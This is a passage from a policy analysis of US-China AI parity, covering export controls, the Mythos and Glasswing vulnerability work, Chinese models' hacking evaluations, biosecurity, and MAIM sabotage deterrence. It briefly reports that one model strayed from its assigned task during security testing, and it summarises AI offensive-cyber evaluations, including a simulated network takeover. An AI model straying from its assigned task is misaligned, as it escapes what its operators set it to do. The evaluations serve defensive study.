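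The conversion used above suggests that Rhodium's strict scenario, with a ratio of 12 in 2027, corresponds to 18 months if China can copy nothing, but to only 9 to 12 months if copying continues as now. McGuire's number is therefore attainable in theory if Washington enforces the chip rules strictly and stops nearly all copying. His own conditions are similarly demanding: an end to all AI chip sales to China, licences for large orders worldwide, no Chinese access to American models or to American chips through the cloud, and an end to sales of the machines that make advanced chips.

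By early December Washington had done only part of this. The H200 licences remained available, the new licences for large orders covered five countries, and the cloud rule applied only within the United States. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important chipmaking machines, expected about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China. A plan that counted on an 18-month delay would rely on policies that do not exist yet.

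### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics of the controls share Kyle Chan's worry that the restrictions will speed up China's chip industry. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time but argues that they also pushed Chinese companies to build a separate industry beyond American influence. Nvidia, which loses sales under the controls, has given Washington the same warning. Events since November fit the warning. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and related services in 2027 and may now move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which cites Reuters. Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting money too, and in December DeepSeek published its code for running one of its models on Huawei chips. As Chinese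 engineers do more work on such software, it becomes easier for others to leave Nvidia.

Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was going to build up its own chip industry anyway. As Anthropic points out, China launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the first controls. The supporters' strongest evidence is that in 2026 Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips Washington had offered to sell it, to protect its own chipmakers. It is hard to keep China dependent on American chips if its government refuses them.

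They also argue that Chinese chipmakers are held back by production rather than money. Chinese companies would buy more domestic chips today if the factories could make them. About 26% of the chips that SMIC, the largest Chinese chip manufacturer, makes with its leading process are usable, compared with 90% for TSMC, according to a CNAS estimate that Heffernan cites. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, a type of fast memory that AI chips need and that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei is closing the gap in linking chips together, though its network still carried less than half as much data as Nvidia's. New orders will pay for improvements in all three areas, but these will take more than a year or two. According to Freedom Bunker, Chinese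 cloud companies expect to invest less in AI overall for now because they cannot replace everything they have lost.

On Rhodium's figures, Chinese self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict export controls by 2030 but could not reverse it. If critics of the controls are completely right, strict enforcement turns slow Chinese chip growth into fast growth, which a transactional policy would have prevented. The American advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy. Washington would have given up sales and goodwill, and its only gain would be a much larger advantage in the years before 2030. If the critics are even partly wrong, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in 2030. Self-reliance could still reverse the benefit later if a Chinese industry that grew up behind the controls overtook its foreign rivals, but nobody has good evidence about whether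 that would happen.

Even if the controls never produce a rival chip industry, they may become less effective as they grow more complex. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted members to cheat, and Moscow still got key technologies. The chip controls have followed a similar course, from two rules in 2022 to a 132-page rule in 2026 that depends on data centres around the world checking who owns their customers.

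### Keeping, trading or redirecting the controls

Once Chinese models had caught up, the US government would have to decide what its export controls were for. Some officials would want to drop them, since they had failed to preserve the US lead.

The case for keeping export controls is strongest if the number of copies of a model that China can run still matters, as it would in a large cyber campaign or in automated research. Supporters also say the controls deter war. Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) argues that because China can outproduce the United States in most goods, only a technological edge would let the US win a short conflict. American companies would keep losing sales and paying compliance costs. Washington would also have to constantly fix gaps in the controls, or the US would bear these costs while chips still reached China.

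Trading away export controls would make sense if Beijing offered something worth more than the remaining delay. Sebastian Mallaby made an early version of this case in the New York Times in April 2026, arguing that since the US can't stop China's progress, it should work with Beijing on AI safety instead, according to Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026). Washington has already used one control as a bargaining chip. In September 2025 it extended its blacklist to any company at least half-owned by listed firms, and within seven weeks, after trade talks with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

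Such a trade is risky because China's concessions may be easier to take back than America's. Washington can restore a rule in a day but cannot recover chips it has sold, whereas Beijing can stop exporting a mineral or abandon a promise at any time. Rented compute is safer to offer. If Chinese companies used American chips through American cloud providers, as in Rhodium's transactional scenario, Washington could see how much they were using and cut them off if Beijing broke its word.

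Officials could also use the controls for a narrower purpose than slowing China's next model. They might concentrate on chipmaking machines and fast memory, since Rhodium's results for 2030 depend so much on Chinese chip production. McGuire notes that in 2024 China bought more of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines, which print circuits onto chips, than every other country combined. Restricting these machines would need Dutch and Japanese agreement, and those ASML has already delivered would keep running for years. Officials could also try to cap China's total compute. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, proposed a limit of 10% of American capacity. In Rhodium's scenarios for 2030, China stays within that limit only if enforcement is strict and its chip production grows slowly. A more modest step would be to make cloud companies identify their customers,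 so that Washington would know how much compute China has even if nobody was blocked.

Beijing can retaliate against any of these measures. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it put export controls on seven rare-earth elements, metals used in products from smartphones to fighter jets, according to Ratner and Danby (2026), in *The Fault Lines in China's Power*. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that this "spooked" the administration into a truce on technology that may sacrifice long-term advantage for short-term calm. The threat of retaliation would matter most if Washington were deciding whether to block chipmaking machines, which China needs more than it needs the H200. Giving way would relieve the pressure, but it would also encourage Beijing to use the threat again. To choose freely at parity, Washington would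 have to stockpile rare earths and pay for refineries outside China years beforehand, whatever it then decided to do with the controls.

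## Protecting systems at home before Chinese models can attack them

The months gained through export controls help only if people use them to repair software. That work has to start well before China's models match America's, because a model with just one dangerous skill is enough for an attacker.

A model's hacking skills can be more or less advanced than its overall abilities. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and found that its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025, while its hacking skills matched those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released two months later in February. Kimi K3 was the best Chinese model overall in July, but TechInformed reports that it never achieved the top grade in one set of 41 tasks involving flaws in a web browser's software, while the strongest comparison models averaged 20 top grades.

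A month later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which tied with Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' general index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai wrote on its page for the model that GLM-5.3 did more than twice as well as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws, and that this ability "developed faster than we expected", although the company had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai kept the same base model and changed only the later stages of training, and the improvement took two months. Chip controls that slow the largest training runs may therefore delay a single dangerous skill much less than they delay general parity.

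### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the preceding weeks, it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

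Anthropic chose those examples, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI thinks the takeover would take a person 20 hours. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. The model failed a separate simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about the safety of power stations.

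Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic made its Mythos model available only to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. When Microsoft repairs a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits, so a few dozen organisations could in principle protect millions of others. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for an equally small group. Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, the Cloud Security Alliance reports.

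### What defenders had repaired

Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Companies working on their own products could fix them quickly, and Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Fixes came more slowly in open-source software, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of such projects, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

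By about the start of September, the scans of open-source code had found 26,153 possible flaws of all kinds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The company's dashboard listed 421, which is still under 2% of the possible flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but the numbers come from Anthropic.

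The 2% figure overstates the danger, because many of the findings are not serious and some are not flaws at all. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries from the ledger, more than it listed as fixed. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five reports from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability.

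In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic won't release the details behind its claims. The mismatch between the ledger and the dashboard supports that objection. AISI's results count against his denial, though AISI tested how well Mythos carries out attacks more than how well it finds new flaws.

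### How long the head start lasted

Most forecasters expected defenders to have more than half a year to prepare. In June, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie predicted that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, expected one in February 2027, ChinaTalk reported. The blogger scaling01 forecast March 2027, but for general ability rather than hacking alone.

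| Event or forecast | Date | Months after Mythos was announced |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 4 |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | Late August 2026 | Just under 5 |
| Tang's forecast | By the end of December 2026 | Up to 9 |
| IAPS forecast | February 2027 | 10 to 11 |
| scaling01's forecast for general ability | March 2027 | 11 |

GLM-5.3 beat all these dates only if it belongs in the Mythos class, meaning it is about as good at finding and exploiting flaws as Mythos was in the spring. Z.ai's main evidence was CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for the newer Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. But its lead over Mythos 5 amounts to about ten of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks. The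 software company Noze explains that the tasks involve bugs already found and disclosed, and that results depend heavily on how much information the tester supplies. One older model's success rate rose from 3% to 17% when it was given more information.

Other tests are more informative. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On that basis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which stands to gain if customers fear Chinese models. But the US government's testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems at hacking. Counting back from its launch, that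 is mid-April, a week after Mythos came out.

GLM-5.3 was less impressive at long operations. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. In November another firm, A Security, planted flaws in newly built web applications, so that no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash matched or beat all five American models tested. None of the five came from Anthropic. The results suggest that within five months a Chinese model roughly equalled the original Mythos at breaking individual programs, while the best American models had moved further ahead.

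If Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, as planned, defenders had 143 days from the announcement of Mythos. Suppose, as before, that a hospital needs four months to install a fix throughout its systems. If Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April and the maintainers took the average two weeks, the fix was ready on 21 April and the hospital finished installing it on 21 August, a week before the release. For a flaw reported on 22 May, the hospital would have finished on 5 October, more than five weeks after the release. To finish in time, it would have had to install that fix in 84 days.

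The four-month figure is an assumption, and Glasswing's counts don't help to check it because they end when a maintainer publishes a fix. A government would need to collect data on how long its hospitals, water companies and agencies take to install fixes to know whether they are ready.

Even the start of the process was too slow. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws from Anthropic's scans by 22 May. The dashboard showed 421 fixed a little over three months later, which implies a pace of just under 100 a month. In May, Anthropic estimated that its scans had already found nearly 3,900 genuine and serious flaws in open-source code. Fixing them all would take more than three years at that pace and more than a year at three times that pace, so the ten-month head start that IAPS predicted would not have been enough at either pace. If Washington and Beijing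 could agree to pause AI development, maintainers would have more time, but they would still have to fix the flaws.

The next head start may be shorter. In mid-2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

### Three ways China could handle a dangerous model

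In July, ChinaTalk published stories imagining what would happen when a Chinese company built its own equivalent of Mythos. The model in the stories, GLM 6, is fictional, but Beijing will face the same choices again with each more capable generation of models.

In the first story, the company publishes the weights. Within days, security researchers and criminals discover what the model can do. An ordinary home computer could not run it, but a gang or terrorist group could rent or buy enough chips. American defenders could at least download the model too, but they get no warning, and everyone needs repairs at once. Attackers would ignore any American ban on using the model, so defenders would need emergency staff and a list of the most important systems prepared in advance.

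In the second story, the Chinese state runs its own version of Glasswing. Ministries and large state companies get the model first and use it to repair their own systems, while China's intelligence service looks for flaws to exploit abroad. Other Chinese companies get access over the following months, and the public eventually gets a weakened version. For the first few months, American defenders would face a patient intelligence service more than criminals, so government networks, defence contractors and telephone companies would need attention first. Hospitals and small firms would have more time to prepare, but someone would need to warn them to use it.

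In the third story, Beijing keeps the full model secret and lets the company release only a weakened version. The attacks fall mainly on countries that have prepared less than the United States, including European suppliers of the chip industry. No public event occurs that could trigger an American plan. Defenders would have to rely on intelligence, on detecting intruders already inside their networks, and on helping allies whose systems are easier to attack.

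ChinaTalk's staff disagreed about the odds. Jordan Schneider gave the state-led scheme a 65% chance, but Irene Zhang thought secrecy most likely, at 45%, because China had hidden strategic projects before, including its early nuclear weapons programme. These are guesses by well-informed people, and events so far haven't exactly matched any of the scenarios.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights, and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems during that time. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. The delay was a real precaution, but it lasted only about as long as maintainers take to fix one serious flaw.

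In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. By November, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of their new models and Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest one, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. These changes should hinder criminals, but they also make China's capabilities harder to judge, because American testers would see the same weakened public model whether or not the government was keeping a stronger one for itself.

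### Biological misuse

Open-weight models may also help people who want to cause disease. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it tested for comparison. CAISI measured how often the model refused to answer, not how much the answers it gave would help an attacker. It also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards, however good they are. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that the biological ability of models would "soon" be enough to do harm.

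The most worrying attacker here is a third party, such as a terrorist group, that has no connection with the Chinese government and may be as hostile to Beijing as to Washington. Threats of retaliation might restrain a state but would have little effect on a group that nobody could identify. The group could use a Chinese model this year and an American one next year, so defences that work regardless of the model are better.

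An attacker with good instructions still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Companies that make DNA to order can check the order and the customer without knowing which model the customer consulted. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that institutions receiving federal research money buy only from suppliers that make these checks. Early detection of outbreaks and stocks of protective equipment also help whichever model an attacker used, and they would help in a natural epidemic. Unlike a software update, immunity can't be distributed to everyone overnight. A few months' warning about a dangerous model would leave time to tighten screening and stockpile protective equipment, but probably not to develop new vaccines.

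### Who pays for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. The measures below give their claim some support, because one company is paying for most of the new ones, and it also built the model that made the measures urgent.

| Measure | Owner | Cost | Status |
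|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to Mythos for makers of critical software | Anthropic | Up to $100 million in credits | Began in April 2026; members joined a wider scheme in October |
| Donations to open-source security groups | Anthropic | $4 million | Paid |
| Defender Advantage Fund, for repairing open-source software | Anthropic | $35 million in credits | Announced in August 2026, starting with pilot grants |
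| Mythos scans of an organisation's own code | Anthropic's business customers | Normal usage charges | Available since August 2026 |
| Stronger models for vetted security staff | Anthropic | Normal usage charges | Three levels of access since October 2026 |
| Federal centre for sharing information on AI threats | Department of Homeland Security | No figure in the AI Action Plan | Recommended in July 2025 |
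| Screening of DNA orders | Federally funded institutions and their suppliers | No figure in the AI Action Plan | Recommended in July 2025 |
| Prompt updates, access controls and activity logs | Every organisation | Depends on size | Long-standing advice |

Only the $4 million in donations is cash out of the $139 million Anthropic has committed. The rest is credit for using its own models, which costs it less than face value and pays mainly for work that AI can do. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the repairs installed. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the new fund will pay for patching live flaws and automating more of the process. That is the right direction, but people still have to check the reports, and Anthropic has said human review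 is the step that limits how fast it can disclose flaws.

This would probably be cheap to fix. About 23,400 of the findings had not reached Anthropic's ledger by early September. If a specialist needed two days to check and report each one, clearing the backlog would take about 210 people a year. At $250,000 a person, that would cost roughly $53 million, which is five times CAISI's reported annual budget but small for the federal government. The two days and the salary are invented, and hiring 210 such specialists quickly would be harder than finding the money. The maintainers would also need money, or the checked reports would pile up unaddressed.

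Small organisations could benefit from using Chinese models to find flaws in their own systems. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 81 cents for each confirmed flaw, while the American models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. Those figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan, but a town's water company could still afford to use DeepSeek's model. The model also strayed from its assigned task more often than the others, which matters when a defender runs it on a working system.

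Finding and repairing flaws more quickly does little for organisations that rely on old equipment. A hospital scanner may depend on software whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago, and a power company can't restart its control systems whenever a fix arrives. Faster patching elsewhere may even leave these organisations worse off, because attackers can learn of a flaw from its published fix.

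Anthropic advises network defenders to use stricter default settings, require more than one proof of identity at login, and keep thorough logs, all of which help even when a particular patch never arrives. A hospital can also keep an old scanner off the internet and away from its other computers. AISI's results give some reason to think such steps would work against a model like Mythos, which succeeded on a network without active defenders. But Mythos got further as it used more computing power, right up to the limit of AISI's test, so an attacker with enough money could probably overcome defences that would stop most others.

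Hospitals and utilities with old systems should expect some attacks to succeed. The White House's August strategy calls for back-ups, which in a hospital could mean spare equipment that shares no software with the main network, copies of patient records that an intruder cannot reach, and staff who have practised working on paper for a week.

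## Deterrence and military planning between equals

Spare equipment and paper records limit the damage from an attack, while deterrence is meant to stop a government from ordering one. The United States has some experience deterring an equal.

### How Washington adjusted to Soviet parity

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he learned that the Soviet Union had reached "rough strategic parity" with the United States since he had left the vice-presidency eight years earlier, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. In *The strategic balance*, a chapter of his 1971 report to Congress, Nixon wrote that American forces had enjoyed "a clear margin of superiority" until the late 1960s. By the time of the report, the Soviet Union had 1,440 land-based intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054, and 350 submarine-launched missiles to America's 656, according to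 Time's *Nixon's World*. The two countries' totals were within 5% of each other.

Nixon did not promise to restore the old margin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*, he preferred the word "sufficiency" to either "superiority" or "parity". In another chapter of the report, *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, he argued that a small numerical advantage now had little military relevance, and that pursuing a large one would be pointless because both countries would spend whatever it took to keep the balance.

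Officials also had to decide how much was enough. In June 1969 Nixon approved the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency*, which contained four tests. Enough American forces had to survive a surprise attack to deter one. The Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first in a crisis. The Soviet Union should not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage than it would suffer. American defences should keep the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch low. The United States could pass all four tests with fewer missiles than the Soviet Union. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, valued the tests as "clear guidelines" for arms talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

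Those talks began that November and produced two agreements by May 1972, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. One limited each country to 200 missile-defence interceptors, a limit later reduced to 100. The other capped their land-based and submarine-launched missiles. By limiting their defences, both governments chose to remain open to retaliation, so neither could hope to strike first and escape it.

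The caps were workable because each government could count the other's missiles. Each side could check compliance without entering the other's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The American satellites used for this belonged to the National Reconnaissance Office, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*. Both countries also had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, above all submarines, so a modest lead in numbers gave neither a reason to start a war.

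The American and Soviet governments struggled to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Nixon assured Congress that American missiles with several warheads posed no threat to Soviet silos, but he feared that the Soviet SS-9, a larger missile with several warheads, might be a first-strike weapon. The 1972 agreement capped missiles but not warheads, and both countries kept adding warheads.

AI capabilities are harder to observe from outside than missile silos. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps notes that much of a country's progress in AI is in data, code and private computer clusters, which outsiders can't easily assess. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more hopeful about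 counting chips and large data centres, but he doubts that outsiders could tell whether a data centre was doing civilian or military work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, adds that private companies play a large part in developing AI and that its uses extend across the whole economy.

A finished AI model is very hard to destroy, because a company can keep copies in many places. But the data centres needed to train its successor, or to run it for an army, are large and few. An attacker could set back a country's AI for months by hitting those data centres, even if every model survived.

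Sufficiency is also harder to define for AI than for nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could destroy the other, extra missiles added little, but officials who expect small leads in AI to grow will never consider any level of AI sufficient. Sufficiency is a more useful standard for armed forces than for models. For example, Washington could require that its forces still be able to communicate and fight after the worst cyberattack that a Chinese model as good as its own could support. It could also require that Beijing gain nothing by attacking first, and that American networks withstand attacks by small groups using open-weight models. The United States could meet all these requirements even after losing its lead in AI.

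### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a form of deterrence designed for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

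The argument starts from a government's fear that a rival alone will have superintelligence. The rival might invent weapons that defeated the government's nuclear deterrent, and the government could not trust a promise not to use them. Before that happened, it could hack the rival's training run, damage the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the site. Such attacks are feasible because frontier training needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most AI companies have poor security. Every major power has the same motive and similar means, and each knows that the others do, so a government that expects its bid for dominance to be sabotaged has little reason to make one.

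The main trigger for sabotage would be full recursive self-improvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that the sabotage would come before a rival could use its superintelligence, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. They liken the sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons with which it could retaliate.

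Hendrycks and his co-authors think governments would threaten sabotage anyway, and want to make the threats safer. They recommend that governments discuss red lines, keep any initial sabotage mild and escalate step by step, and build data centres far from cities. They also advise against hardening AI projects so heavily that rivals take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. This limit on hardening resembles the 1972 US-Soviet limit on missile defences, since both rely on each country staying vulnerable.

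Parity weakens the motive for sabotage. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that Beijing has little reason to fear American domination if Chinese models stay almost as good as American ones. At parity, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would matter mainly if AI self-improvement could give one side a decisive advantage. Each government would then watch for signs that the other was about to gain one.

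### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, considers the case in which the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to stop it. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he puts the chance that the United States would back down at 60%. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

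| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a serious delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States carries on | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

One analyst estimates that the United States would back down in 60% of cases after serious sabotage, though he acknowledges that China's decision would depend partly on how it expected Washington to respond. Some of the other 40% of cases might end in war.

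China would have to detect a US bid for superintelligence before it could sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could reliably detect the other's bid. In his example, American spies see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is racing towards superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud service. They might also miss a new training method that needed few extra chips. A government that spies on a rival's laboratory to gauge its progress can also use what it learns to catch up, so the rival has good reason to treat any spying as theft.

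Hendrycks and Khoja reply that self-improving AI would probably take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the claim that deterrence needs precise red lines, but it is weaker against Arnold, because everyone notices when a power grid fails, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing. Even with public test scores, Kimi K3's lag in July could have been anywhere from one to eight months.

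Sabotage also has to come at the right moment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligence, explains in *Refining MAIM* that the plan assumes outsiders can detect when a project has reached a stage at which stopping it would prevent superintelligence. Delaney thinks a determined country might continue in underground data centres or spread training over many sites, though this would be slow and expensive. Sabotage would be least useful against an open-weight model, because copies would remain all over the world.

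A group of RAND researchers raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that gives up its AI project to avoid sabotage loses the project, and a country that suffers sabotage loses much the same thing, so it might as well try. A simple formula helps here. Let V be the value of winning, c the cost of trying, and s the chance that sabotage stops the attempt. Trying is worthwhile if

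(1 − s)V > c

In an invented example where winning is worth 1,000 and trying costs 50, sabotage deters a rival only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow the project by forcing the rival to pay for defences, and that a rival who ignored repeated sabotage would reveal its intentions and justify a stronger response. That could be enough to deter the rival. But the stronger response would then be deterring the rival where sabotage could not, and it would be hard to distinguish from retaliation, which they say MAIM does not depend on.

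The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a more pessimistic critique. If the first country to build artificial general intelligence wins everything, each government will prefer building a dangerous system to losing, and may release it unfinished to get ahead of its rival. The critique calls this the "suicide region". Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such critics that the danger comes from the race and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the source of the danger, but the threat of sabotage also gives a government a reason to hide its project and finish quickly.

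In his paper for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon rejects an assumption shared by both sides of this dispute, that superintelligence would let its owner dominate a country with nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, in an operation nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks or smuggle weapons into the attacker's ports. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. If he is right, a country could lose the AI race and survive, which removes the best reason for a preventive attack.

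But Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that leaders might attack because they believe a rival's AI will make it invincible, even if they are wrong. Nuclear forces that can plainly survive an AI-assisted attack would therefore help stability by protecting the country that has them and making its leaders less likely to panic.

### Equal models and unequal forces

The speed at which an army adopts AI can matter more than its country's lead in models, because armies fight with the models they have already installed. American forces reportedly used a 20-month-old model to plan operations against Iran. If China's models were six months behind America's but its army put them into service in 12 months, Chinese units would have models 18 months behind the American frontier, slightly better than those of American units. If the Chinese army took 24 months, its units would be 30 months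 behind the frontier and ten months behind American units.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy. The Cipher Brief reports that he thought it was now riskier to adopt AI too slowly than to adopt it imperfectly, and that he merged several overlapping innovation offices into a smaller group. But the budget did not change to match. Aaron Estes, the former defence official, thinks the main obstacle is turning prototypes into systems that troops trust. That takes clean data, clear rules on who may use the AI and for what, and connections to old equipment that was not designed for it.

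Many military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. Under its contract with the Pentagon, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or field equipment. In March the Army announced Project ARIA to develop AI that works when communications fail, but the project is at an early stage.

The government and its suppliers may also disagree about how to use a model. If the dispute keeps the armed forces from using one of the country's best models, the country loses some of the military value of its lead in AI. Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified American networks, and it had a $200 million Pentagon contract. It refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. A federal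 appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its work on drones. In December 2026, DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating.

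Much less is public about China. The Cipher Brief describes rapid work on autonomous drones, a military doctrine that includes drone swarms, and a political system that can direct civilian AI companies to help the army. It also cites research from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek in its health service. Medical use is weak evidence of fighting ability, and nobody outside China can see how well its units use AI in realistic exercises. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its army has little recent combat data of its own. The Pentagon had AI on classified networks without a new law, so The Cipher Brief oversimplifies when it claims that Washington must first pass one while Beijing could put its technology industry to work for the army "tomorrow".

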